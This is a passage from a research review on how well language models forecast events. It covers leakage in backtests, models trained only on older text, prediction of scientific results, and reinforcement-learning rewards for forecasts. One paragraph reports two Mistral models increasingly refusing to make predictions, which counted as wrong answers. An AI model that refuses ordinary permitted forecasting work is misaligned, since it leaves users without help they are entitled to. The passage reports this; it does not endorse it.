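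Economists call this method regression discontinuity. It provides little evidence about leakage in earlier years, and it can also miss leakage near the cutoff. Few people have yet written about events from the week before the cutoff, and some questions that resolve the week after it are already practically decided. Both make the jump smaller.

Li and colleagues compared two models on questions from the last quarter of 2024, which fell before DeepSeek-V3.2's cutoff but after GPT-5.1's. DeepSeek scored 0.136 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.204 (lower is better), although they were about equally good on questions that neither could have seen. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to leakage. But DeepSeek's later cutoff also gave it more legitimate knowledge of late 2024, and the comparison can't separate the two effects. They have stronger evidence in the sharp rise in each model's error at its own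 cutoff, by about 0.13 for GPT-5.1 and 0.17 for DeepSeek. A gradual loss of recent knowledge would be unlikely to produce such a large step at two different dates.

The other option is to compare the model with a control model that couldn't have seen any of the answers. If the tested model's average error rises by 0.08 from the earlier to the later questions and the control's rises by 0.05, the estimated effect of leakage is the difference, 0.03. This method, called difference-in-differences, can estimate leakage over the whole earlier period, and adding the estimate to the measured Brier score gives an adjusted score. The control doesn't have to be equally skilled, but its knowledge has to go out of date at the same rate. If the control is too weak to gain much from recent knowledge, the tested model's gain from it looks like leakage. When Zhang and Stadie replaced a well-matched control,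 GPT-5, with the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo, one leakage estimate rose from 0.020 to 0.055.

They also tried the jump method on the two Qwen copies, whose documents covered only events before April 2026. The leaky copy showed a jump of 0.052 at that date, and the clean copy showed one of 0.012. At a date four months earlier, where no jump should occur, the estimate was −0.014. The method found the planted leakage in the right place but overstated it, as the actual inflation averaged only 0.024 per question. Because 83% of the planted outcomes were No, the leaky copy had learned to favour No in general, which hurt its scores on later questions and widened the jump.

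### Leakage in leading models

Zhang and Stadie looked for jumps at the stated cutoffs of four leading models, using MiniMax-M3 and Claude Opus 4.7 for comparison. They also compared GPT-5.5 with two earlier OpenAI models, using forecasts those models had submitted to ForecastBench before the outcomes existed. Positive values suggest leakage.

| Model and comparison | Jump at cutoff | 95% interval |
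|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, other models | −0.009 | −0.055 to 0.055 |
| Kimi K2.6, other models | 0.022 | −0.092 to 0.066 |
| GPT-5.4, other models | −0.051 | −0.130 to 0.007 |
| GPT-5.5, other models | 0.034 | −0.007 to 0.070 |
| GPT-5.5, stored live forecasts | 0.078 | 0.057 to 0.124 |

Only the last result is significant. The two estimates for GPT-5.5 are compatible because the comparison models were trained on text up to January 2026 and may have learned some of the same outcomes. If they did, subtracting their scores would hide part of the leakage. Stored live forecasts can't contain leakage because they were made before the outcomes were known.

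The evidence against GPT-5.5 is good but not conclusive. The comparison used only 60 questions from before the cutoff. The same kind of analysis also produced jumps of up to 0.048 at dates with no cutoff, and some of these were statistically significant, so its intervals are probably too narrow. Even so, the lower end of GPT-5.5's interval is above those false jumps. Subtracting 0.078 from GPT-5.5's advantage over the crowd would probably overcorrect, because the planted documents showed that a jump can be about twice the actual inflation.

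In a separate comparison with GPT-5 as the control, none of five models showed significant leakage around July 2025. One of them, a Qwen model, may have been trained on data from both before and after that date, so the comparison would have missed leakage that was equal on both sides. The method did detect leakage that other researchers had documented on programming problems from LiveCodeBench. The success rates of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on these problems fell by 9.0 and 9.5 percentage points at their own cutoffs, relative to models with later cutoffs. Claude's result became marginal after Zhang and Stadie adjusted for problem difficulty.

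A model without a significant result may still be affected by leakage, because these tests could reliably detect only effects larger than 0.046 to 0.111, depending on the model. They would usually have missed leakage of 0.03, which is enough to change a ranking.

### Which backtest results hold up

Leakage mostly raises a model's scores, so poor results are easier to trust than good ones. A model that forecasts badly in a backtest would probably have done no better forecasting live with the same information.

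Good results are credible if the researchers ruled out leakage in advance by using questions that resolved after the model's release and whose deadlines have passed, with evidence saved before the outcomes. ForecastGym's results come close to this standard. Claims that a model matched human forecasters are much weaker when the questions are older and a date filter was the only protection on the model's searches. Those scores can't establish that the model matched humans, but it may have, since Paleka and colleagues don't show that fixing these faults would lower any published score.

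Comparisons between models are safer than absolute scores if none of the models could have seen the answers. Even then, the model with the latest training cutoff has more recent background knowledge, so a better score may not reflect better reasoning. If some of the models could have seen the answers, small differences in score mean very little, because the available corrections are too imprecise to distinguish a real advantage of 0.02 from a gain of the same size caused by leakage.

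The rule that questions must resolve after a model's release also limits backtests of leading models to the last few months or years. To test forecasts of earlier events, such as the financial crisis of 2008, researchers need models trained only on text written before those events.

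## Experiments that control what a model has read

To separate what a model learned in training from what it found in the day's news, researchers have to control what it has read. Some ask a fixed model about later and later events without letting it search. Others train new models only on text from before a chosen date, or test models on scientific results that were new when the researchers wrote the test.

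### Questions further and further from the cutoff

Dai, Teehan and Ren (2025), in *Are LLMs Prescient?*, built Daily Oracle, the set of news-based questions that includes the one about a body in a Detroit trash can. They tested eight models, without access to news, on a version with 16,783 yes-or-no questions and 14,727 four-option questions, covering January 2020 to December 2024.

Average accuracy on the yes-or-no questions fell from 64.7% at the start of the period to 50.7% at the end, which is about what guessing would get. On the four-option questions, it fell from 58.3% to 51.7%, while guessing would get 25%. Dai and colleagues report declines of 21.55% and 11.33%, which are relative figures equal to about 14 and 7 percentage points.

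Refusals caused part of the decline on yes-or-no questions. Two Mistral models increasingly refused to predict the future, and the researchers counted every refusal as a wrong answer. One of the two got only 36% right in 2024, below the 50% expected from guessing. Without the Mistral models, yearly average accuracy fell by 9.5 percentage points between 2020 and 2024, compared with 11.9 points for all eight models.

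The table gives the percentage of four-option questions that four of the models answered correctly.

| Model | Training cutoff | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | April 2024 | 76.9 | 77.7 | 74.3 | 69.4 | 61.8 |
| GPT-4 | April 2023 | 70.6 | 70.6 | 66.8 | 56.4 | 51.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | March 2023 | 52.4 | 54.2 | 50.7 | 47.9 | 47.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | September 2021 | 50.3 | 50.4 | 44.4 | 41.5 | 43.1 |

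GPT-4's accuracy dropped sharply around its cutoff, as expected once its training data no longer covered the events. But Claude lost eight points between 2021 and 2023, when its training data still covered them. Dai and colleagues suggest that text from before September 2021 is overrepresented in many training collections, partly because more websites have since blocked web crawlers. The effect of the cutoff also varied. Among the five models with known cutoffs, accuracy fell faster after the cutoff in only six of the ten comparisons (five models, two types of question).

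GPT-3.5's results are the most informative about forecasting, because it has three full years of questions after its cutoff. Its accuracy hardly changed over those years, going from 44.4% to 43.1%, so whatever it relied on went out of date slowly, if at all. That may have been general knowledge of how companies and governments behave, or it may have been clues in the wording of the questions, which don't go out of date. DeBERTa, the small model that Paleka and colleagues trained on this dataset, did well from such clues.

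Chi and colleagues also found that accuracy without search dropped after the cutoff. They warn that a knowledge-only test can greatly overstate forecasting ability if it includes events that were already under way before a model's cutoff. The size of this effect depends on the model. Removing questions about such events changed the accuracy of a Gemini model with a January 2025 cutoff by less than two points, because only 12 of its 120 questions were of this kind.

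### Missing facts and weaker inference

A model's accuracy could decline because it lacks recent facts, or because it reasons less well about a world that has changed since its training. Dai and colleagues tried to separate these explanations by giving the models news articles. In one version, a search tool returned the five most relevant articles from before a set date, no later than the day before the question resolved. Newer articles generally helped, but accuracy still declined over the years. Llama 3 8B sometimes did worse with articles from before its own training cutoff than with none.

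In another version, the models received the article that each question was based on. Accuracy rose to around 90%, but for most models it was still somewhat lower on later questions. Dai and colleagues conclude that the models' internal representations had gone out of date, so that even a model with the right article would benefit from further training.

The large gain suggests that missing facts explain most of the low accuracy on recent questions. ForecastGym also found that missing information mattered more than misreading. But when an article contains the answer, the question tests reading comprehension rather than how well the models infer an outcome from earlier evidence.

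The remaining decline also has a simpler explanation than outdated representations. A model that misreads the article for a question from 2020 may still answer correctly because it remembers the event, whereas for a question from late 2024 it has only the article. Its accuracy would therefore be lower on later questions even if it read all the articles equally well.

*A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that unfamiliar language alone can lower accuracy. The researchers trained TypewriterLM on English text from 1700 to 1913 and compared it with modern models on a benchmark of choosing the most sensible continuation of an everyday scene. They kept scenes about long-standing activities such as cooking and fishing, then had Claude rewrite a set of them in the prose of around 1800. The accuracy of Qwen3-4B, a modern model, fell from 66% to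 54%, while TypewriterLM's rose from 36% to 40%. If the rewriting had only made the questions harder, both models' accuracy would have fallen, so the style must have mattered. But news prose changes far less in four years than English has in two centuries, so style probably explains little of the decline on Daily Oracle.

### Compressing text published after training

Researchers can also test next-token training on new material without asking any questions. They take text published after a model's cutoff and measure the same penalty that the model received in training. A model with a low penalty could also compress the text well, because a compression program can use short codes for whatever the model considers likely. A token to which the model gives a probability p takes −log₂ p bits, so a token at 50% takes one bit and a token at one in 1,024 takes ten. The compression rate is the size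 of the compressed text as a percentage of the original:

100 × (sum of −log₂ p over all tokens) / (8 × length in bytes).

Tan, Li and Shen (2026), in *Uncheatable Eval*, calculated this rate for 80 pretrained models on 7,000 samples of text from July 2026, including news, fiction, scientific papers and computer code. Google's Gemma-4-31B had the best overall rate. Its rate on news was 7.46%, so it would need about 597 bits for a 1,000-byte (8,000-bit) passage. Qwen3.5-0.8B, a much smaller model, would need about 865.

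Larger models were consistently better. The rate for a model with P billion parameters was roughly

3.200 × P^(−0.290) + 5.328,

which gives 8.5% for one billion parameters and 7.0% for ten billion. This formula accounts for 91.5% of the variation between the models. Some of the text may have been in training data, since copies can circulate before the recorded publication date. But the models could hardly have memorised most of it, so the advantage of larger models on familiar text carries over to text they have never seen. Models that compressed technical text better also tended to score higher on the MMLU exam, although larger models do better on both, so the correlation doesn't show that one ability produces the other.

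Predicting new text is still very different from predicting new events. The seven-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023, had a rate of 8.23% on the July 2026 news, slightly better than the 8.60% of Qwen3.5-9B, a 2026 model. The three extra years of news that Llama 2 lacked evidently mattered less than other differences in how the two models were trained. Most of a news article is ordinary language and lasting facts. The first sentence also usually reports what happened, so the model reads the outcome before predicting the rest.

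*Is Your LLM Outdated?* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study, shows how much the choice of text matters. It tracked a similar measure over time for models of that period. BBC news became harder to predict after a model's release, but new Wikipedia text did not. GPT-4o classified 92% of the sampled BBC texts as being about recent events and 98% of the sampled Wikipedia texts as being about historical ones. Scientific preprints even became easier to predict around March 2024. Zhu and colleagues suspect that scientists had begun to write more like ChatGPT, in which case the improvement came from a change in the text rather than in the models.

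Zhu and colleagues also tested the models on forecasting questions. Newer versions of Claude, Gemini and GPT started out more accurate than older ones but declined faster. This could be because a model that remembers more loses more accuracy when it can no longer rely on memory. Dai and colleagues criticise the test for having only 2,769 questions, spread unevenly over time, which made accuracy fluctuate too much to show a clear trend.

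Larger models get steadily better at compression, but these gains don't seem to carry over fully to forecasting. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) tested four Claude models and two Qwen models on prediction-market questions. All four Claude models had Brier scores of about 0.19, only 0.024 to 0.033 better than the base rate. Newer and more expensive Claude models were not significantly better than the others, and Opus 4.6 was significantly worse than Opus 4.1. Size helped only the weaker Qwen models, of which the smaller did worse than the base rate and the larger matched it.

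### Training models on text up to a set date

Using a current model to forecast events from before its training cutoff obviously leaks later information into its forecasts. In *Lookahead Bias in Pretrained Language Models*, Sarkar and Vafa (2024) gave Llama 2 transcripts of calls between companies and investors from September to November 2019 and asked it to predict each company's risks for 2020. It mentioned "COVID-19", a term that did not exist when the calls took place, in 6.8% of its answers.

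Most leaks are harder to spot, so Sarkar and Vafa also had a model predict the winners of very close US House elections from the candidates' biographies. Economists often treat such elections as practically random, so nobody should be able to predict much more than half of them. The model got 70–80% right where the winning margin was between 0.5% and 2%.

Telling the model not to use later information didn't stop the leaks. Hiding a company's name didn't reliably help either, because a model could identify 70% of the companies from the rest of the text. Arunkumar and colleagues cite similar evidence from Lopez-Lira and co-authors (2025), who found that models recalled economic data from before their training cutoffs even when told to respect an earlier cutoff.

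A chronologically consistent model avoids the problem because its training data stops before the events. *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models* (He, Lv and colleagues, 2025) introduced ChronoGPT, a family of models with one version for each year from 1999 to 2024, each trained only on text available by the end of that year. Fine-tuning has to follow the same rule, since examples written in 2025 would reintroduce later knowledge. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) therefore describes versions fine-tuned on text from before the same cutoff. Researchers can test the 1999 version on more than two decades of later events.

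These models are small, because old text is scarcer and each cutoff requires a separate training run. *DatedGPT* (2026) describes twelve models with yearly cutoffs from 2013 to 2024. Each has 1.3 billion parameters and was trained from scratch on about 100 billion tokens, which took about 2,000 hours of processor time. *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (2026) describes models with up to four billion parameters, trained on up to a trillion tokens. Its models approach Gemma-3-4B, a small modern model, in common-sense reasoning and comprehension.

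Text written before the cutoff can still contain hindsight. Sarkar and Vafa give the example of a collection of old financial news that covers only companies that survived until much later. A model trained on this collection would learn that companies hardly ever fail.

Most forecasts with these models have been about share prices. In one study, He and colleagues used ChronoBERT, a related family of models, to predict the next day's returns from financial news. Investments based on its output had a Sharpe ratio (average return relative to its variability) comparable to that of investments based on leading models with no date limit. They conclude that memory of later events had given the leading models little advantage on this task. Arunkumar and colleagues found a clearer advantage with their DatedGPT models, which predicted returns better when the training data covered the period in question.

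*Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* likewise reports strong average returns in later periods. None of these models could have remembered the prices, so their training must have taught them something that applied to later news. But the language model doesn't make such forecasts alone. In He and colleagues' method, the language model turns each news item into numbers, and a separate statistical model learns how those numbers relate to returns. They point out that this second model can make up for the language model's weaker comprehension. The returns therefore show that old text can teach a language model to summarise new text usefully, but not that the language model knows what will happen next.

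### Above-chance guesses without knowledge of the outcome

Arunkumar and colleagues used ChronoGPT and DatedGPT as controls to measure what modern models remember. They named a quarter between 2000 and 2024 and asked the models whether the first official estimate of US economic growth for that quarter was above 2% a year. Seven modern models reached AUCs of 0.66 to 0.83.

Models can score above 0.5 on these questions without having seen the outcomes in training, so 0.5 is a misleading baseline. The AUC was 0.48 when each question went to a ChronoGPT version whose training data ended before the outcome. But the version with a 2011 cutoff, used alone, scored 0.64 on all 100 questions, 47 of which had outcomes that its training data could have included. On the other 53 it scored 0.59, with a 95% interval from 0.44 to 0.73. The versions with cutoffs in 2015 and 2019 scored 0.66 and 0.70 on the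 outcomes that their training data couldn't have included, though these were only 37 and 21 questions.

A model can do this without knowing anything about particular quarters. Suppose growth was strong in 20 of 50 quarters in one period and 35 of 50 in the next. A model that gives every quarter in the first period the same probability, and every quarter in the second a slightly higher one, has an AUC of 0.65. It has learned or guessed which period was better, but it can't distinguish between quarters within either period.

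The effect was even larger in another test, in which Arunkumar and colleagues gave models dates on which the Federal Reserve had changed interest rates and asked whether it had raised or lowered them. DatedGPT models that could not have seen the answers in training scored 0.79 on 31 questions. Predicting that rates would keep moving in the same direction as before scored 0.54 on the full set of changes. The researchers couldn't identify what the models were relying on, so they drew no conclusion from this test.

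After a correction for multiple comparisons, six of the seven modern models were still significantly better than the ChronoGPT versions whose training data predated the growth figures. These six had evidently memorised some outcomes. None of the modern models was significantly better than the 2024 version of ChronoGPT, whose training data also covered nearly all the outcomes, so it is unclear whether larger models memorise more.

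It is also unclear how much this memory would improve an economic forecast. The researchers had the models read Federal Reserve documents and used the models' readings to help estimate current growth. With models that could have known the outcomes, the error ranged from 0.9% higher to 3.4% lower than with the control. The test could reliably detect only improvements of about 9% to 13%, and the underlying estimates were no more accurate than an average of past growth.

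### Models trained on historical text

Models with much earlier cutoffs allow tests over far longer periods. Besides TypewriterLM, these include Ranke-4B, a family with cutoffs from 1913 to 1946, and the Polish models of *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), whose cutoffs fall before 1918. The largest described in detail is talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model that Levine, Duvenaud and Radford trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931 (*Introducing talkie*, 2026).

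Levine and colleagues gave talkie nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events and measured how surprising each was to the model, in bits per byte. Surprise rose for events after 1930, particularly those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. Luo and colleagues tested TypewriterLM on 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025 and found a similar rise around its cutoff. For Llama 3.1, a modern model, surprise stayed roughly flat, falling slightly towards the present.

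These curves confirm that the models contain little information about events after their cutoffs, but the curves don't measure foresight well. A 1930 model would assign a low probability to a description of a satellite launch partly because of the vocabulary, even if it rated space travel as likely. A fairer test would compare each true description with an equally modern one in which something else happened. Levine and colleagues plan to test further how forecasts improve with model size and worsen with distance from the cutoff.

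Keeping later text out is difficult even with a cutoff a century ago. An earlier version of talkie could name Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and list laws he had signed, and the current version can give some details of the Second World War and the United Nations. Luo and colleagues traced TypewriterLM's information about the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 to a library catalogue. Some journals in the model's training data were dated by the year their series began, so volumes from decades later passed the date filter.

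In these tests, no historical model gave correct information about more than 0.9% of events after its cutoff. This is only partly reassuring, because the models also remember little of what they were supposed to learn. Under the stricter marking scheme, which also required the right year, the best version of TypewriterLM recalled 6.2% of events before its cutoff and 0.1% of those after it. If it recalls leaked events at the same rate as earlier events, about 1.6% of the later events leaked into its training data.

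Historical models can also be tested on skills that didn't exist in their time. Levine and colleagues showed models trained on pre-1931 text a few examples of functions in the programming language Python, then gave them new problems with 100 attempts at each. Larger models solved more problems, but every correct answer was either a single simple line or a small change to one of the examples. In the most interesting case, talkie was shown a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places forward, and it wrote the decoding function by changing a plus sign to a minus sign. Levine and colleagues take this as a sign that talkie understands inverse functions, but it could also have been luck, since talkie had 100 attempts and needed to change only one character.

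### Predicting the results of experiments

The outcome of a scientific study is hard to look up beforehand, and thousands of new studies appear every month. *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (2024) introduced BrainBench, which tests whether models can tell real findings from altered ones. Each of its 200 test cases pairs the original summary of a *Journal of Neuroscience* paper with a version that has a different result. According to *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, the altered version might replace "decreases" with "increases" or swap the roles of two brain regions, but it still reads coherently.

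The researchers calculated the perplexity of each version, which is the exponential of the average next-token penalty, and took the version with the lower perplexity as the model's choice, rather than asking the model a question. The models chose the real result 81.4% of the time on average, and every model did better than the 63.4% average of the 171 neuroscientists who took the test. Human accuracy was only 66.2% on the fifth of answers with the highest self-rated expertise.

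The summaries dated from 2023, so some might have been in a model's training data. The researchers looked for signs of memorisation and found none, but such checks are weak evidence because the methods that Shi and colleagues tested were poor at identifying training text.

The models might also have identified the altered versions from traces of editing. GPT-4 wrote some of them, and text from a language model can have a recognisable style. But the models' lead over the human experts was even larger on the versions written by neuroscientists, so GPT-4's style can't explain the result, though human edits might also leave traces.

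A more basic limit is that BrainBench shows the test-taker both the actual result and an alternative, so the test-taker only has to judge which fits better with the background and methods in the rest of the summary. A scientist planning an experiment has to think of the possible results first and then say how likely each one is.

In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026), other researchers applied the same kind of comparison to AI research by having models predict which of two ideas would do better on a benchmark. Small models fine-tuned for this task matched or beat leading general-purpose ones. The test is narrower than predicting research success in general, because all the benchmarks were about language processing and the results came from public leaderboards.

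Unpublished projects protect better against leakage, but they are scarce. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) tests its system on 35 new ideas that researchers had recently tried. Even if each idea provided an independent comparison, a system would need to get 23 right (66%) to beat guessing at the usual significance threshold.

*Science Prediction Universe* (2026) keeps the outcomes of laboratory experiments hidden until a system has made its final prediction. It has 116 scored tasks in fields such as chemistry and medicine, 16 of them private. But it tests agents, which can search the literature, install scientific software and run simulations for hours. A high score would show that an AI system can predict experimental results. As in the tournaments, though, it would be hard to tell how much the language model had learned in pretraining.

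### Pretraining without search or fine-tuning

BrainBench can test the effect of pretraining alone because it needs only the probabilities a model gives to text. The researchers compared purely pretrained models with versions of the same models fine-tuned for conversation, and the pretrained ones were about two to four percentage points more accurate. The ability therefore can't have come from fine-tuning, which may have slightly distorted the probabilities. This comparison is hard to make in a tournament, because a purely pretrained model doesn't reliably answer questions or use a search tool.

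Smaller models did about as well as larger ones on BrainBench, unlike in Tan and colleagues' compression test. This suggests that the task depends on patterns that are fairly easy to learn from scientific text. *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) supports this. It compared models trained on scientific papers in the normal order with models trained on reversed text, which read a study's conclusion before its methods. Both did equally well on BrainBench.

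A reversed model is never trained to predict a result from the text before it. It can still learn which results go with which methods, and that was enough to choose the real finding. Success on BrainBench is good evidence that models learn relationships from next-token training that extend to new studies, but the task doesn't require anything like working forwards from causes to effects.

Training an existing model further on neuroscience papers also improved its accuracy on BrainBench. The gain came from reading more of the relevant literature, without any reward for predicting results correctly.

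## Training models on resolved forecasting questions

Once an event is over, developers can score a model's forecast and train the model on that score. Researchers test whether this works by training a model on questions from one period and testing it on questions from a later one. Nearly all the results so far come from backtests, so they depend on keeping later information out of both training and testing.

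### Learning from forecasts that beat the crowd

Halawi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models*, built a system around GPT-4 that searched for news, wrote arguments for and against each outcome, and combined several forecasts. They took questions from five forecasting sites. They used questions that had resolved by 1 June 2023 for training and tuning, and tested the system on 914 that opened after that date.

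To make training examples, the researchers had GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 produce 16 forecasts per question, using different prompts and articles, and kept those that scored better than the human crowd. This rule can select for luck. If the crowd says 60% and the event happens, an unjustified forecast of 95% scores much better than the crowd's. To limit this, the researchers discarded forecasts more than 15 percentage points from the crowd's and averaged each remaining forecast with the crowd's. Of 73,632 forecasts, 13,253 passed, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4 on the 6,000 most recent.

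Every training example ended in a probability within 7.5 points of the crowd's, and the outcomes only determined which examples were kept. The model therefore learned at least as much from human forecasters as from the outcomes.

On the test questions, GPT-4 scored 0.206 without news or fine-tuning and 0.186 with news. Adding the fine-tuned model lowered the score to 0.179, while the human crowd scored 0.149. The news therefore accounted for about three quarters of the improvement. Some of the remaining 0.007 may have come from combining two models rather than from fine-tuning, since the fine-tuned model scored 0.182 on its own.

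### Rewarding forecasts once the outcome is known

Reinforcement learning makes fuller use of the outcomes, because it adjusts the model according to how well each forecast scored. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Future-as-Label*, describe a typical procedure:

1. The researchers choose a past date and generate a question about an event that was still to come.
2. The model receives the question and news articles published by that date.
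3. It writes four separate answers, each with its own reasoning and a probability at the end.
4. A second language model, which can read later news, determines what happened.
5. The training program scores each probability and subtracts the average score of the four.
6. It then adjusts the model's parameters to make answers with above-average scores more likely and the others less likely.

As in a backtest, nobody has to wait for results, but the events must have happened after the model's training cutoff.

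The procedure is a form of group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. In symbols, the advantage of answer i is its reward minus the group's average reward:

Aᵢ = rᵢ − (r₁ + … + r_K) / K.

Turtel and colleagues (2026) use the logarithmic score as the reward, while other researchers use the Brier score, both with the sign flipped so that higher is better. Suppose a model trained with the Brier version gives the four answers below and the event happens.

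| Forecast | Reward, −(p − 1)² | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | −0.49 | −0.255 |
| 50% | −0.25 | −0.015 |
| 60% | −0.16 | 0.075 |
| 80% | −0.04 | 0.195 |

The 80% answer gains the most, even if the event's true chance was only 30%. A single outcome is therefore a poor guide to which forecast was best, but both scores still reward honest forecasts over thousands of questions.

### How training can reward overconfidence

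A simpler reward would give one point for a forecast on the right side of 50% and nothing otherwise. Forecasts of 51% and 99% would receive the same reward, so the model would have no incentive to avoid exaggerating its confidence.

Rewarding whichever answer is closer to the outcome favours exaggeration. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening and the model gives two answers, 70% and 90%. The 90% answer is closer whenever the event happens, which is seven times in ten. Under the Brier reward, the 90% answer scores 0.08 higher than the 70% answer when the event happens and 0.32 lower when it does not. The 70% answer therefore scores higher on average, by 0.3 × 0.32 − 0.7 × 0.08 = 0.04. A method that records only which answer was closer ignores the size of these differences.

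Turtel, Franklin and Schoenegger (2025), in *LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future*, trained two models with 14 billion parameters. Each model made pairs of differing forecasts on thousands of questions from Polymarket, a prediction market, and learned to prefer the forecast closer to the outcome in each pair. After training, the DeepSeek model had a Brier score below 0.05 on 32.8% of test questions, up from 23.2%, and above 0.5 on 8.5%, up from 7.5%. More extreme forecasts would increase both shares. The average score still improved, so the model's forecasts had probably been too cautious before training.

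Standard GRPO has a similar fault, because it also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In a group of two answers, the better one always gets +1 and the worse one −1, however far apart their rewards were. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) compared versions with and without the division in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*. With the division, 39.3% of forecasts were in the lowest or highest tenth of the scale, many of them exactly 0 or 1, compared with 7.9% without it.

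The overconfident model gave a probability of zero that Trump would say "Ukraine" at least 20 times at a press event with Macron. The model trained without the division sometimes gave answers that switched between English and Chinese or turned into gibberish. The researchers reduced this by penalising such text and any answer without an explanation.

### Gains on later questions

The experiment with pairs of forecasts used training questions that resolved from July to mid-December 2024 and 2,300 test questions that resolved over the following weeks. Microsoft's Phi-4 improved its score from 0.221 to 0.200, and the DeepSeek model improved from 0.212 to 0.197. The much larger GPT-4o scored 0.196.

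Turtel and colleagues also trained copies of both models with randomly assigned preferences. These copies saw the same questions and news but couldn't learn which forecasts had been better. Phi-4's copy scored 0.214, so about a third of its gain didn't depend on the outcomes. The DeepSeek copy didn't improve. Only the properly trained models could learn how the training events had turned out. Those outcomes are information, so the researchers go too far in concluding that the rest of the gain didn't come from extra information.

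Turtel and colleagues trained models with reinforcement learning on 10,000 Polymarket questions and later added about 100,000 generated ones. The best version used ReMax, an algorithm that compares each reward with a learned estimate instead of the group average. With seven answers combined per question, it scored 0.190 on 1,265 later questions, against 0.215 for the untrained model, 0.202 for OpenAI's o1 and 0.151 for the market. A ReMax model trained on only the 10,000 questions scored 0.199. It is unclear how much of the further gain came from the extra questions and how much from combining answers.

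In simulated trading, the trained model earned $52 on bets costing $433, and o1 earned $39. The untrained model also made a profit, so training can't explain all of the $52. The simulation assumed that every bet went through at the last quoted price plus one cent.

The gains in the 2026 experiment were larger. Turtel and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B on 5,120 questions with forecast dates up to January 2025 and tested it on later ones. Its Brier score on 293 Metaculus questions fell from 0.247 to 0.179. Qwen3-235B, which is seven times as large but did not get this training, scored 0.211. Combining seven answers from the original Qwen3-32B only lowered its score to 0.239.

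The test period began in February 2025, but Alibaba released the Qwen3 models in April 2025 without stating a training data cutoff. The original training data may therefore have included some outcomes. That would also have helped the model before the extra training, so it probably doesn't explain the improvement, unless the extra training made the model rely more on memorised information.

### Making training questions from news

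In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) argue that yes-or-no questions give a noisy training signal, because a model with bad reasoning still has a 50% chance of being right. They trained OpenForecaster, an eight-billion-parameter model, mainly on questions with a short written answer. One of their example questions is who will be confirmed as Ukraine's prime minister by 17 July 2025.

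The questions came from about 248,000 articles that five news outlets published between June 2023 and April 2025. DeepSeek-V3 drafted three questions from each article, and Llama-4-Maverick filtered them.

| Stage | Questions remaining |
|---|---|
| First drafts | 744,963 |
| Clear, forward-looking and answerable from the article | 295,274 |
| Best question from each article | 157,260 |
| No answer given away in the wording | 150,500 |
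| Short answer that is not a number | 62,279 |
| Resolution after 1 January 2024 | 52,183 |

Over 40% of the selected questions contained the answer in their text, so the check for leaked answers was essential. The second model rewrote the passages that revealed the answer, and a text search removed any questions that still contained it.

The researchers tested the effect of filtering by training copies of Qwen3-8B on different versions of the data. Training on 30,000 unfiltered questions made the model worse at forecasting, perhaps because it learned to look for the answer in the question. Training on 30,000 questions with the leaks removed made it better, and training on 10,000 fully filtered questions improved it more. *Curating the Future*, the version presented at the ICML conference in 2026, also reports that training directly on uncurated questions lowers performance.

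Filtering can't remove the clues that come from writing questions with hindsight. For example, asking which country will face a new 25% US tariff by a certain date implies that some country probably will.

### A reward for written answers

OpenForecaster gives one answer and a probability q that it is right. Another language model checks whether the answer matches the true one, allowing for differences such as a missing middle name. Chandak and colleagues adapted the Brier score to this format:

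S = 1 − (1 − q)² if the answer is right, and S = −q² if it is wrong.

Higher is better here. If the answer has a chance c of being right, the expected score is

c(2q − q²) − (1 − c)q² = 2cq − q².

The average reward is highest when q equals c, so the model does best by stating its honest confidence. But that maximum is only c², so a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns at most 0.01 on average, hardly more than the zero for answering "Unknown" with a probability of zero. A model trained with this reward alone gave that answer on about 40% of questions.

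The researchers therefore added one point for a right answer. The same 10% guess now scores 0.1 + 0.01 = 0.11 on average, and the model still scores best by stating q honestly, because the extra point doesn't depend on q. "Unknown" answers fell to about 4%. When the researchers rewarded only right answers and ignored q, the model's stated probabilities became so unreliable that its average score S was negative, worse than if it had always stated a probability of zero.

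### OpenForecaster's results

The 302 test questions came from five outlets that weren't in the training data, and resolved between May and August 2025. The researchers checked the resolution dates with a search tool, removed unsuitable questions by hand and didn't look at test results until they had settled on their method. Each model received up to five short extracts from news articles published at least a month before the question resolved.

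OpenForecaster answered 33% of the questions correctly. It had a better score S than OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which has about 15 times as many parameters. It was more accurate than Qwen3-235B but less accurate than several other large models. On 86 questions from FutureX, an outside benchmark, it was the most accurate model. On 449 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, it did better than DeepSeek-R1 but clearly worse than gpt-oss-120b.

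Some of OpenForecaster's advantage over larger models could come from more recent knowledge rather than from learning to forecast. It was trained on events up to April 2025, while Pęzik and colleagues found that gpt-oss-120b's answers about news worsened for events from September 2023 onwards. Comparing OpenForecaster with the same model before forecasting training avoids differences between model families, but the trained version may still benefit from more recent knowledge.

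Learning also transferred poorly between question formats. In a smaller experiment, training on 20,000 written-answer questions raised a model's accuracy on such questions from 19.3% to 22.4% and its score S from −0.009 to 0.086, but didn't improve its forecasts on yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. Training on 20,000 yes-or-no questions improved its Metaculus forecasts, but raised S on written-answer questions only to 0.004. A general improvement in reasoning about events should have helped with both formats. But the two sets of questions came from different sources and periods, so format may not be the only reason for the poor transfer.

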